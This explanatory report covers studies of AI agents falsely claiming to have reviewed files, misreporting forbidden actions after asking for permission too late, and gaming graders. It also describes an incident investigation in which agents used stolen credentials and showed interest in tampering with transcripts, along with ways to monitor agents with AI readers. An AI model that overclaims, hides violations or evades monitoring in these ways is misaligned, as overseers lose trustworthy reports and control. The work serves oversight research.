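Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench, published in September 2026, to test claims about reading. Agents had to review a collection of files and write a short brief on it. There were five collections, each with between one and four planted defects:

- 100 files of code from a billing service, to check for security risks
- 100 files that configure a company's servers and networks
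- 221 files of code from a payments service, to decide whether it was ready for release
- 240 files of mathematical proofs, to decide whether they were ready for sign-off
- 519 documents from a software team's list of pending work, to plan its next few weeks

Eight commercial models ran in their developers' own software, such as Claude Code and Codex, and four open-weight models ran in Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs. Every collection was small enough for the commercial models to process at once. The instructions asked the agents to explain what their review had covered and did not pressure them to exaggerate.

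To measure which files the agent had opened, the researchers listed every line of text that appeared in only one file. They counted a file as opened if the result of a tool call contained at least one of its unique lines, however long the file was. Seeing only the file's name did not count. An AI reader then compared the agent's final message and brief with the list of unopened files and decided whether the agent had admitted the gap, left it out or claimed a complete review. When the researchers repeated this step eight times, the AI reader gave the same verdict every time for 91% of the incomplete runs.

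### Claims of complete reviews

| What happened | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent opened every file | 366 (32.1%) | 342 of 1,055 (32.4%) |
| Agent left files unopened and admitted it | 152 (13.3%) | 367 of 478 (76.8%) |
| Agent left files unopened and did not mention it | 213 (18.7%) | 273 of 650 (42.0%) |
| Agent left files unopened and claimed a complete review | 409 (35.9%) | 720 of 1,237 (58.2%) |

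Agents left files unopened in 67.9% of runs and gave misleading reports in 80.4% of those runs. In the most extreme example, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 proofs and reported that it had read them all "in full". By contrast, Claude Opus 5 told the user in one run that it had read 74 proofs line by line and that the unread ones were "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

Whether a silent omission is misleading is more open to argument. In one run, GPT-5.6-terra truthfully wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but it had not opened 85 of them. Some readers would feel misled, while others would point out that compiling a file is not the same as reading it. Counting omissions also changes how models compare. Grok 4.6 made an explicit false claim in only 9.8% of its incomplete runs, the lowest share of any model, but it did not mention the gap in another 65.9%. If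 both count as misleading, the share of misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

A claim of a complete review was therefore weak evidence of one. Even if all 366 agents that opened every file made this claim, only 366 of 775 such claims (47%) would have been true.

Agents that overclaimed missed defects 1.8 times as often as agents that opened every file. Some of that difference may come from the mix of tasks, because defects were harder to find in some collections. But agents reported 83.2% of defects when all the relevant lines had appeared in their tool results, and only 1.8% otherwise. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, but their users knew the review was unfinished.

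Even if a log shows that an agent read a file, the agent may not have checked the argument in it. A model given one of the faulty proofs by itself sometimes restated the faulty step in its correct form and then certified that every step was justified.

The percentages can't be applied to ordinary work. The researchers used large collections with scattered defects partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce overclaiming. They also refined the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against it. The study does show that models from several developers made false claims about feasible tasks without anyone pushing them to, even though they could have admitted the gap in their work.

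### Handing work to other agents

One possible remedy for unfinished reviews is to divide the reading among subagents, which the main agent starts and directs. Smyth and colleagues tested this in 1,200 additional runs with six Claude and GPT models, requiring delegation in half the runs and prohibiting it in the other half.

| | Delegation prohibited | Delegation required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files opened | 86.9% | 97.3% |
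| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Misleading reports among incomplete reviews | 276 (80.7%) | 183 (93.8%) |

The researchers conclude that delegation improved coverage but not honesty. For a user, though, the total number of misleading reports matters more than the percentage in the last row, and that total fell by a third because there were fewer gaps to misreport.

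The gaps that remained may have been harder for the main agent to notice. Anthropic has acknowledged that Claude Opus 5 can pass on a subagent's claims without verifying them. A main agent that does this can make a false report with no reason to think it false.

### False reports after unauthorised actions

*The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) examines what agents report after taking a forbidden action. Its test set, CAPE-Bench, contains tasks with simulated tools in which one fact, such as a line in a policy, decides whether an action is permitted. When agents had seen that fact and took the forbidden action anyway, 5% of Gemma 4's reports were false, compared with 7% for gpt-oss, 46% for Qwen3.8 and 71% for Muse Glimmer. All four are open-weight models, and an AI judge labelled the reports.

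False reports often came after an agent had asked for permission too late. One agent carried out an action, then asked for approval as if it had not yet acted. When the request was denied, it reported, "permission was denied, so I could not complete it". Across 1,081 violations, 70% of the agents that made a late request then gave a false report, compared with 8% of the others.

Differences between models explain some of that gap. Muse made late requests in 43% of its violations, but it misreported about 70% of the time whether or not it had made one. After the researchers adjusted for model and task, a false report was 2.8 times as likely after a late request. Late requests are therefore still a useful warning sign, and they are easy to detect from an event record. A supervisor at the refund shop can't tell from a request to approve $140 that the agent has already paid it. But the shop's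 record has separate times for the approval and the payment, so software can flag any request that came after the payment.

Fayyazi and colleagues inserted the true activity log before the agent wrote its report. Among runs with a late request, the share of false reports fell only from 80% to 71%. This suggests that most of the false reports did not happen because the agent had lost track of what it had done.

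### What users notice

Agents also misreport their work in everyday use, though the evidence for this is less precise than the evidence from tests. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents. With the help of an AI reader, they found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 22.58% of those episodes, the agent had misreported its work, typically by saying that a feature worked when the developer could see that it didn't.

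The 22.58% figure is a share of complaints, not of all agents' reports. It comes to about 3,640 episodes, so at most 18% of sessions contained one. The true number of false reports could be higher, because the count includes only those that a developer noticed and objected to in writing. The developers had also chosen to make their sessions public, so they may not be typical.

Misreporting made up a growing share of complaints over the period, even as complaints became less frequent overall. Tang and colleagues suggest that developers of AI models may find it easier to reward working code than honest reporting. But when the researchers analysed code-editor agents and command-line agents separately, the rise was not statistically significant in either group. Misreporting made up a larger share of complaints about command-line agents, and these agents became more common later in the period,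 which could account for part of the trend.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) draws on a broader set of complaints. The researchers searched 163,487 Reddit posts and found 4,367 that described an agent handling a delegated task in a way the user did not expect. They sorted these failures into 23 kinds, including misrepresenting actions. They used the posts to identify kinds of failure, not to estimate how common they are, because people are more likely to post about unusual or infuriating experiences and almost half of the 4,367 posts came from one forum for Claude users.

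They also surveyed 73 experienced users, who tended to rate the most severe failures as the hardest to notice. If those users are right, complaints are an especially poor guide to the worst false reports.

### When is a false report a lie?

A false report is a lie only if the agent judged it to be false at the time. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents*, give the example of an agent that reports "All tests passed" when the log contains a failed test. The log proves that the report is false. To show that it is dishonest, an investigator needs evidence of what the agent judged to be true, such as reasoning just before the report in which the agent acknowledges the failure. Without it, Xiao and colleagues would call the case inconclusive on honesty.

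By that standard, OverclaimBench measured false and misleading statements, not lies. Fayyazi and colleagues call the false reports in their study lies because the agents had the relevant facts in front of them. That is some evidence of lying, but models can overlook facts in a long record. The researchers also tested whether a simple classifier could read the decisive fact from a model's internal activity. The classifier scored 0.94 for Muse but only 0.03 for gpt-oss, so "lie" is probably a fairer word for Muse's false reports. Even for Muse, the score reflects what the model represented when it acted, which may differ from what it judged to be true when it wrote the report.

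Whether an agent misreports by mistake or knowingly matters mainly to whoever has to fix it, because a clearer record may help with mistakes but may do little about deliberate misreporting.

### Why agents might overclaim

Smyth and colleagues offer two explanations, both about training. Developers train agents partly by trial and error, with software, another model or a person grading each attempt. If the grader sees a convincing summary but can't verify the work, an agent that claims to have read everything may score better than one that admits it didn't. Training then rewards agents for appearing to succeed, which is an example of the wider problem of gaming a measure.

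The second explanation applies even if the grader makes no mistakes. Suppose every training task is short enough for the agent to finish. Doing the work and claiming to have done it then always occur together, so training can't teach the agent which one matters. The agent may learn only to end with a claim of completion, and nobody will notice until it faces a task long or tedious enough to leave unfinished.

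There is some direct evidence that a poor grader can cause deception. According to VentureBeat's *The truth serum for AI*, OpenAI researchers trained a model against a deliberately weak grader, and its answers became more deceptive over time. OpenAI also said that o3, one of its 2025 models, made false claims about its own actions because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. Outsiders can't easily check that explanation.

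Either mechanism may have produced the results in OverclaimBench, but this is conjecture because the study did not vary how the models were trained. The paper argues that harder tasks increase the incentive to overclaim, since finishing them takes more work but claiming to have finished does not. METR's finding that cheating was more common on its hardest tasks fits this idea. But difficulty alone can't explain both that finding and Advani's, which was that false success was more common on easier tasks, where agents claimed completion after very little exploration.

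More capable models may not solve the problem either. Within the Claude and GPT families, OverclaimBench's delegation experiment found no sign that more capable agents were more candid about incomplete reviews.

### Training agents to admit faults

After the problems with o3, OpenAI trained models on impossible tasks, rewarded them for honestly admitting failure, and reported that this reduced false claims. Yet the GPT-5.6 models, which came later, gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete OverclaimBench runs. Nobody tested the same models without the training, so we can't tell whether it helped them. It may have taught them to admit when a task is impossible, but not when they left a possible one unfinished.

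OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes another approach, which the company calls an early proof of concept. The model completes a task and then, when asked, writes a separate "confession" about any instructions it broke. According to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, Manas Joglekar, Jeremy Chen, Gabriel Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to do this. ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* reports that confession training made up a quarter of the process.

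The grader rewards the confession only for honesty, and nothing in the confession can lower the reward for the original task, so a model that cheated has no reason to hide it in its confession. In the experiment with the weak grader, the model's confessions became more honest even as its answers became more deceptive.

In a follow-up post that Willison (2026) quotes, four OpenAI researchers compare a confession to an anonymous tip line on which the model can report itself and still keep its original reward. They hypothesise that this will produce "maximally honest confessions". But because the model keeps the reward for cheating, confession training doesn't discourage cheating, so someone still has to read the confessions and act on them. A confession also can't reveal an error that the model hasn't recognised.

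### Required statements and checked evidence

An operator who can't retrain a model can still change what its reports must include. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Failure-Transparent Agents* on 100 simulated tasks in which a tool had visibly failed. They gave six models either no special instruction, an instruction to claim only what they had observed, or a form with four required fields: status, evidence, limitation and next action. Fayyazi and colleagues tried the same form on Muse after unauthorised actions.

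*PRIME* (2026) describes a stricter system, in which software keeps a ledger of checked evidence and a gate blocks conclusions the evidence does not support. The main experiment used Qwen2.5-32B, an older model, on 480 tasks.

| Situation | What the agent had to work with | False or unsupported reports |
|---|---|---|
| A tool has failed | No special instruction | 22.8% |
| | Instruction not to make unsupported claims | 9.3% |
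| | Four required fields | 0.8% |
| Muse has acted without authority | No required fields | 31% |
| | Four required fields | 29% |
| The agent must draw a conclusion from evidence | Ordinary set-up | 13.0% |
| | Requirements and ledger shown to the agent | 26.7% |
| | Gate added | 0.0% |

After tool failures, the required fields raised the share of useful responses from 74.9% to 98.8%. But every task in that test had failed, so the results can't show whether the fields make agents doubt work they have done correctly. Among the first three models tested, most false claims were responses to prompts that demanded a definite answer or asked the agent to hide the failure. With neutral prompts, the rate of false claims was already close to zero.

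Agents in OverclaimBench still overclaimed when neutral prompts asked them to explain the scope of their reviews. One plausible reason is that an agent gets an error message when a tool fails but no message when it leaves a file unopened. The form may therefore help less with unfinished work than with failed tools, though neither study tested this.

The form's effect also varies by model. In another of Fayyazi and colleagues' tests, it raised gpt-oss's false claims of compliance from 16% to 42%. Using it on Muse only where a classifier predicted a false report cut the share of false reports from 85% to 39%. Operators should test the form on their own agents before relying on it.

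The results from *PRIME* suggest that showing an agent the evidence is not enough to make its reports match it. The fully informed agent reported 67 conclusions that its own ledger contradicted. The gate reduced unsupported reports to zero because it is designed to block them, so the result depends on the software checking the right things. In a file review, software could similarly fill in how many files the agent opened, instead of leaving that to the agent. In the proof review, the user would then have seen "1 of 240" beside the claim to have read them all. An AI reader could check claims that are harder to verify by counting, but it can make mistakes too.

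Preventing an unauthorised action also prevents a false report about it. Fayyazi and colleagues tested a system that screens each action and sends repeated warnings to an approver. Across three models, the share of test episodes in which the agent committed a violation and then misreported it fell from 9.6% to 1.1%.

### Sound uses of a self-report

A self-report helps an operator decide what to check, and some of its statements deserve more trust than others. An agent that admits a failure is worth believing at first, since an unnecessary check usually takes a few minutes and an unnoticed failure may do much more harm. None of these studies measured how often agents admit to failures that did not happen, so an operator should watch for that too. A self-report may also be the easiest place to learn what the agent assumed, although it may not list every assumption.

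| Statement at the refund shop | Sound use | Unsound use |
|---|---|---|
| "I refunded 60 dollars to the customer's card" | Find the payment and compare the amount and account | Count the refund as completed |
| "I could not confirm the customer's identity" | Hold the refund and ask a person to check | Assume that identity was confirmed in every other case |
| "I assumed the customer did not want a replacement" | Ask the customer | Treat it as the only assumption |
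| "I reviewed all 300 disputed refunds" | Compare the claim with the log, then check a sample of the decisions | Sign off the review |

An agent's word may be enough for work that is easy to redo and whose faults are obvious, such as a draft email that the user will read before sending. Releasing money, closing an incident or showing an auditor that the organization followed its rules should require evidence beyond the agent's word.

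The shop can also measure how reliable its agents' reports are. Suppose agents told customers about 9,412 refunds in week 2, but the payment company recorded 9,400. At least 12 of those statements were false, and at least 12 customers may be waiting for money that isn't coming. Matching each statement to a payment would identify the false statements and any unreported refunds. Repeating the comparison for each new version of the agent would show whether an update had made the reports more or less accurate.

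## Can other AI systems read the logs and write the reports?

The refund shop can use ordinary software to match its agents' statements to payments. But it has to read the conversation to find out whether an agent gave in to a customer who had no right to a refund, and its staff cannot read all 10,000 conversations each week. An AI could read them much faster, but its report would also come from a language model, so the shop needs to know how often it is wrong.

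Organisations that test AI models already automate some of their log reading. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used AI readers to look for cheating in its tests because people could not feasibly read every transcript. After an agent in a UK AI Security Institute (AISI) test proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project, staff reviewed all 122 runs with a mix of automated scanning and expert reading.

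### From transcripts to a report

The head of customer service could have an AI reader go through all 190 of week 2's failed foreign refunds and write her a report, instead of reading a sample herself.

The first step, selecting the runs, doesn't need a language model. In Docent, the research lab Transluce's tool for analysing transcripts, database queries do the filtering and counting, and a language model then reads the results. Transluce describes the queries as fast and deterministic, meaning that the same query on the same data gives the same answer.

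Some transcripts are too long for a model to process at once, so they have to be split into pieces. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*, an open-source tool that AISI helped to build, has functions for splitting them. Splitting can hide a problem that spans two pieces. If an agent got around its refund limit by issuing two 70-dollar refunds on one order, each piece might show a single permitted refund.

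The AI reader then labels each transcript against written criteria. "Does the refund differ from the price paid, converted at that day's rate? If so, quote both amounts" is a much better criterion than "Did the agent handle the currency properly?", which is too vague. Meridian Labs gives a two-sentence prompt for detecting reward hacking (scoring well in a way the user did not intend) but warns that it is too simple for real use. Docent can turn a loose description of a behaviour into detailed criteria, according to the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*. Its default output is "match" or "no match" with an explanation that cites the transcript, according to Transluce's *search and clustering*.

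Next, a model groups the explanations. An example in Transluce's *analysis plans* sorts failed attempts to open files by root cause. The shop might learn that 92 refunds used the wrong currency, 61 misapplied a foreign consumer rule and 37 had no clear cause. Clio, which Anthropic built to study how people use its Claude models, works similarly. A model extracts facts about each conversation, software groups similar conversations, and a model names the groups and sorts them into broader ones.

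When there are thousands of runs, the software can summarise each one, then summarise the summaries in batches until one page is left. This method is called hierarchical summarisation, and Anthropic has used it to monitor agents that operate computers.

Finally, the report needs links back to the transcripts. Docent keeps a "reading plan" that lets a person trace each claim to the runs behind it. Transluce's *docent agent* warns that each step can cite only what it received directly. If the last step received 190 explanations and no transcripts, its citations lead to explanations, and the head of customer service has to trace those back another step to see what the agent did.

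### What summaries leave out

*Write Once, Check Many* (2026) measured how much evidence is lost when a model judges an agent from a summary. The model had to decide whether each of 159 runs by agents that operate a computer broke a policy. The score, AUC, is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen violation as more suspicious than a randomly chosen compliant run, so guessing would score 0.5.

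| What the model read | Length in tokens (pieces of words) | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Full log | 16,800 | 0.896 |
| Narrative summary | 2,100 | 0.770 |
| Structured summary plus every action that changed something | 14,900 | 0.855 |
| Summary by a specially trained model, or the full log if the summary ran too long | 4,400 | 0.844 |

The model that wrote the summaries had seen every tool call. The evidence missing from the summaries was mostly in file contents and command output, which make up most of the log. At the refund shop, the model might write that the agent read the returns policy and issued a refund, but leave out the policy's exclusion of sale items. The specially trained model recovered more than half of the loss at about a quarter of the full log's length, so it is a reasonable alternative for a shop that can't use full logs.

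Summarising in layers can lose more information. The shop's 10,000 run summaries might be condensed into 200 batches of 50, then four larger batches, then one page. Counting the run summaries, that makes four rounds of summarising. If each round had an 80% chance of keeping a 60,000-dollar refund, the chance that it reached the page would be 0.8⁴, or 41%. The shop can avoid this by having ordinary software copy every loss above 1,000 dollars to the top of the report.

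### How LEDGER links claims to evidence

A summary usually follows the order of events, but a reviewer often starts from a claim and wants to know what supports it. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a system that builds a graph while an agent works, so that reviewers can find this support.

The bottom layer consists of trace records (messages, tool calls, results and times), which ordinary software extracts from the session. A second AI system, the tracer agent, groups these into evidence nodes, such as a command together with its output. It then groups evidence nodes into workflow nodes, which represent phases such as planning, inspecting, executing, validating and making a claim. Files, tables and other objects get their own nodes, and six kinds of link connect the parts.

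| Link | Meaning | At the refund shop |
|---|---|---|
| Frames | A requirement or plan sets the context | The customer's request frames the run |
| Uses | A step takes something as input | The refund call uses the order record |
| Produces | A step creates or changes something | The refund call produces a payment |
| Informs | A finding shapes a later step | The returns policy informs the decision to pay |
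| Checked by | A later step tests a result | The payment is checked by a look-up at the payment company |
| Supports | Evidence justifies a claim | The look-up supports "I refunded 60 dollars" |

A reviewer can start from "I refunded 60 dollars", follow the links to the look-up and open the payment company's reply. If there is no "checked by" link, the agent may never have verified the payment.

Kim and colleagues warn that the layers deserve different amounts of trust. The trace records preserve what the software captured, but the groups and links are the tracer agent's interpretation. A wrong "supports" link could mislead a reviewer the same way as the green ticks in the Microsoft interface. But LEDGER lets reviewers inspect how the tracer built the graph, which helps them tell an agent's mistake from a tracing mistake. Kim and colleagues demonstrate the system on a data analysis and a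 coding task, but two examples can't show how often the links are wrong or whether reviewers catch more errors with them.

### How often AI readers are wrong

When labels are well defined, AI readers can agree with people almost as well as people agree with each other. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared labels from people and an AI reader on 48 logs of agents deceiving one another in simulated social situations. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Two people scored 0.792 against each other, and the AI reader scored 0.709 against people.

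Percentage agreement is a poor measure of a reader's accuracy when problems are rare. An AI reader that never flagged a refund would agree with people on 99.9% of the shop's cases and miss every bad one. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) reports a milder case between two human annotators. They labelled 80 conversations with an agent that takes food and drink orders and agreed on 72, but one found 15 defective conversations and the other found nine, with only eight in common. Chance would have produced 74% agreement, so kappa, which corrects for chance, was (0.90 − 0.74) ÷ (1 − 0.74), or about 0.61.

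Zhang and colleagues mainly studied how many real defects the automated checks on this agent caught. In one batch, people found nine recurring problems and the checks caught two. In a batch of 100 conversations, people confirmed 23 defects and the checks caught none.

These figures are weaker evidence about AI reading than they seem, because the system's pass-or-fail decision ignored its AI reader's scores and depended only on crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules. The AI reader wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 described problems with the shopping cart or the order confirmation. The scoring form had only three categories, and the AI reader filed 113 of the 114 under "brand voice". None of the notes caused a conversation to fail. The firm could fix much of this by adding categories and sending the notes to someone who can act on them.

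Better categories would not prevent every missed defect. The AI reader did worst on problems that depend on several parts of a conversation, such as a confirmation that refers to an offer three messages earlier. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found a similar weakness when it compared three AI readers with the majority verdict of three people on 200 cases from coding agents. The AI readers agreed strongly with people on narrow checks, such as those on file reading, but struggled to judge whether an agent had followed its instructions, which requires tracking its actions through a whole log.

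False alarms can come from a badly framed question. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes an AI reader that counted errors against agents that had only reported them. At the shop, this would be like marking "The customer says the lamp cost 600 dollars" as a false statement by the agent. Three new AI readers separated assertions from reports and agreed well with one another on 10,992 items. This consistency doesn't show they were right, and people had not yet finished labelling the comparison sample.

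Chen, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability*, give both error rates for a related task, checking written claims against evidence. Their system flagged 1,270 of 1,435 problem claims (88.5%) and wrongly flagged 295 of 900 supported ones (32.8%). Most of its flags were right because 61% of the claims in the test had problems. If only 1% had had problems, fewer than 3% of its flags would have been right.

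### Nine correct flags out of 209

The refund shop has ten seriously bad refunds among 10,000. Suppose its AI reader catches 90% of the bad refunds and wrongly flags 2% of the sound ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Sound | 200 | 9,790 | 9,990 |
| All | 209 | 9,791 | 10,000 |

Only 9 of the 209 flags are right, so the reader's precision is 4.3%. The reader is still useful, because staff could read all 209 flagged transcripts in about ten and a half hours and find nine of the ten bad refunds. If they read 209 transcripts chosen at random, they would probably find none.

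A report that 2.09% of refunds were bad would be wrong by a factor of about 21. If p is the true share of bad refunds, the share flagged is 0.9p + 0.02(1 − p), or 0.02 + 0.88p. Solving for p gives:

p = (observed rate − 0.02) ÷ 0.88

With an observed rate of 2.088%, p is 0.1%, or ten in 10,000. Epidemiologists use this correction, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, for medical tests.

The correction is unreliable when bad cases are this rare. If the false-alarm rate is really 2.1% but the shop still uses 2.0% in the formula, the reader flags about 219 cases and the formula gives 21 bad refunds, twice the true number. If the rate is really 1.9%, the estimate falls below zero. To know the rate to within 0.1 percentage points, the shop would need people to label about 75,000 sound transcripts, more than seven weeks of refunds. Zhang and colleagues also point out that if a reader flags nothing,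 no correction can recover the true rate of bad refunds.

The shop can get a much steadier estimate by having staff check the flags first. That removes the false alarms, so the estimate depends only on the catch rate. If staff confirm nine bad refunds and the reader catches 90%, the estimate is 9 ÷ 0.9, or ten. If the 90% comes from a test in which the reader caught 36 of 40 planted errors, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 76% to 97%, but the estimate would only range from 9 to 12. This assumes that staff judge the flags correctly and that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones.

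### How METR and Redwood read 1,300 transcripts

The most demanding published use of AI to read logs is probably the outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR staff and one person from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board. They used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript.

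Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, often directing trees of subagents, did most of the transcript reading. The investigators ran 12 sweeps over all the transcripts, each looking for one kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or deceiving people. For every section of every transcript, the model listed the most relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the top-rated entries and a random selection of others, went back to some of the transcripts and wrote an analysis. The sweeps produced well over a thousand pages, and the investigators did not have time to read much of the analysis from several of them.

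METR calls these AI readers "often-unreliable" and gives examples:

- One missed a large amount of data while preparing a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.
- A sweep for agents that considered alerting humans produced ten hits, of which three to six were real.
- An early sweep for deception failed to pick up forged tool results. A later sweep found them in 96 transcripts but still missed some known cases.
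- Under a strict definition, about 20% of agents showed interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50%.

The investigators checked the AI readers' work against known answers where they could. To find out whether they had the right transcripts, they had an AI reader look for the agent that wrote each of 100 randomly chosen messages. It found the exact action for 93 and a likely author for six more. The investigators also had to reconstruct when each action took place, and they tested this by hiding known times and trying to predict them. Half the predictions were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. OpenAI supplied the true times of 20 actions as a further check.

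A failed search by an AI reader is weaker evidence. In an earlier check with fewer transcripts, the investigators identified the writers of only three of 15 messages about the attack. A more detailed search by OpenAI found six.

The timeline and the estimate of how complete the data was are therefore more trustworthy than the findings about what agents intended. METR reports that agents rarely reasoned about hiding from people, but this finding rests largely on GPT-5.6 Sol's reading, and METR accepts that the sweeps could have missed stronger examples. The investigators read selected passages themselves but often lacked the context to verify an AI reader's account. They think a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. But three people could not have done the work by hand in the time they had.

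### When the agent and the AI reader share a model

GPT-5.6 Sol was also the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that, as a reader, it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The AI reader's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI reader, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change.

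METR saw no specific case of an AI reader lying but could not rule it out. The investigators did not compare GPT-5.6 Sol with another developer's model, so the shared model may not be the cause, and a different model might also come to accept an agent's version of events.

An AI reader is likely to share some of the agent's errors, though. If an agent misreads an ambiguous line in the refund policy, a reader built on the same model may make the same mistake and pass the refund. If training has rewarded a model for confident summaries, it may both write them and rate them too highly. Models from different developers can share errors too, since they learn from much of the same text. The same concern applies to Anthropic's index of how much of its AI research Claude leads, because the company's own models do the rating.

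Shared errors also limit what a second AI reader can add. If a second reader had the same error rates as the first but made independent mistakes, it would confirm about eight of the shop's nine correct flags and only four of the 200 false ones. A second copy of the same model, using the same criteria, would probably repeat most of the false alarms.

Operators can reduce the risk by choosing a reader that is a different model from the one under test, which AISI notes the tools allow. They can also give the reader less to interpret. In OverclaimBench, Smyth and colleagues gave the AI reader only the agent's finished work and the software's record of which files it had opened, so the agent's reasoning could not sway the reader. However, the AI reader was Claude Opus 4.8, and some of the agents it judged were newer Claude models.

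### Conditions for using an AI-written report

Before relying on an AI reader, an overseer should test it on a sample of the same kind of runs that people have labelled. The sample needs enough bad cases to measure how many the reader misses and enough sound ones to measure false alarms. Two people should label it separately, since Zhang and colleagues' annotators each missed defects. The organization should repeat the test whenever it changes the reader's model or criteria, and after major changes to the agents.

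The report should publish both error rates for each criterion, because a reader that is good at spotting wrong currencies may be poor at spotting customers who pressured an agent. Each finding should link to the passage in the original transcript, with enough of the conversation around it for a person to disagree. For the shop's bad refunds in one week, the report might include this:

| Item | Entry |
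|---|---|
| Coverage | 10,000 of 10,000 transcripts, each read whole |
| Criterion | Refund seriously wrong in amount or recipient, version 4 |
| AI reader | A model from a different developer than the agents' model |
| Flags | 209, all read by staff, 9 confirmed |
| Missed cases | Reader caught 36 of 40 planted errors |
| False alarms | Reader wrongly flagged 2% of sound runs |
| Estimate | About 10 bad refunds (9 to 12, given the uncertain catch rate) |
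| Evidence | A link from each of the 9 refunds to the passage and the payment record |

If staff have not yet read the 209 flags, the report should present them as cases to check, without estimating how many refunds were bad.

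## How are reported measures gamed, and what reduces it?

Gaming a reported measure means improving it without improving what it stands for. Suppose the refund shop promises the team that runs its agents a bonus for any week in which the AI reader flags fewer than 150 refunds. Of the reader's 209 flags, 200 were false alarms, so the team could prevent every bad refund and still miss the bonus. But the team could earn the bonus in an afternoon by loosening the reader's criteria so that it flags fewer refunds, even if the reader then missed more bad ones.

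The economist Charles Goodhart gave the best-known warning about gamed measures after the British government tried to control inflation with money supply targets. His law, as quoted in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006), holds that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed on it for control purposes". In the 1970s, the psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion about statistics in social policy. He argued that the more heavily decision-makers rely on a number, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was supposed to track. Campbell's law therefore covers harm to the work itself, as well as the loss of information that Goodhart described.

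### Paying for one task can cost effort on another

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed how this can happen without any dishonesty. A worker divides effort between two tasks, t₁ and t₂, at a personal cost C(t₁, t₂). The employer can measure only the first task, imperfectly, and pays a bonus of α for each unit of it. The worker adds effort to the first task until the cost of a little more equals α, and to the second until that cost is zero. From their general solution, the best bonus is:

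α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂) ÷ (1 + rσ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂² ÷ C₂₂))

- B₁ and B₂ are what a little more effort on each task is worth to the employer.
- C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how quickly extra effort on each task becomes more costly as the worker does more of it.
- C₁₂ is how much effort on one task raises the cost of extra effort on the other.
- r is the worker's dislike of risk, and σ² is the noise in the measure.

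The numerator, which matters most here, is the value of the measured task minus the value of the unmeasured work that the bonus displaces.

A human clerk at the refund shop closes tickets and checks whether customers are entitled to refunds. The shop counts only the closed tickets. Suppose t₁ hours of closing tickets and t₂ hours of checking cost him ½t₁² + ½t₂² + ½t₁t₂ − 6t₁ − 6t₂, in tens of dollars. The last two terms mean he likes doing some work for its own sake. An hour of closing tickets is worth $20 to the shop, and an hour of checking is worth $60.

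| | No bonus | Bonus of 15 dollars per hour of closing |
|---|---|---|
| Hours closing tickets | 4 | 6 |
| Hours checking entitlement | 4 | 3 |
| Value to the shop, before the bonus | 320 dollars | 300 dollars |

The clerk works an hour longer, the count of closed tickets rises by half, and the shop is worse off. If the measure has no noise, the formula gives 20 − 60 × ½ = −10 dollars, so the shop shouldn't pay a bonus.

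The result depends on the two tasks competing for effort. If checking a customer's order made it quicker to close the ticket, C₁₂ would be negative and a bonus for closing tickets would encourage checking too. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that a fixed wage is best, even for a worker who doesn't mind risk, if both tasks draw on the same pool of attention and the unmeasured one is essential. They also suggest giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one person and the rest to another. The shop could have one agent issue refunds and another check whether customers are entitled to them, without rewarding the second for speed.

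### Who might game a report on agents?

An agent can game a measure because training has rewarded it for this, or because it discovers during a run how the scoring works. Overclaiming and the cheating that METR found are the best-documented examples. Smyth and colleagues also cite work by Højmark and others suggesting that training by trial and error can make models more sensitive to what they believe graders reward, sometimes at the expense of honesty. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes an OpenAI agent whose written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat an evaluation by skipping its tests.

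The team that operates the agents may game its measures to win a bonus or a larger budget, or to keep the project from being cancelled. It can change what counts as completed, drop awkward cases from the denominator, or pass difficult refund requests to human staff before the software counts them. The most detailed evidence of such gaming comes from hospitals and schools, not from teams that run AI agents.

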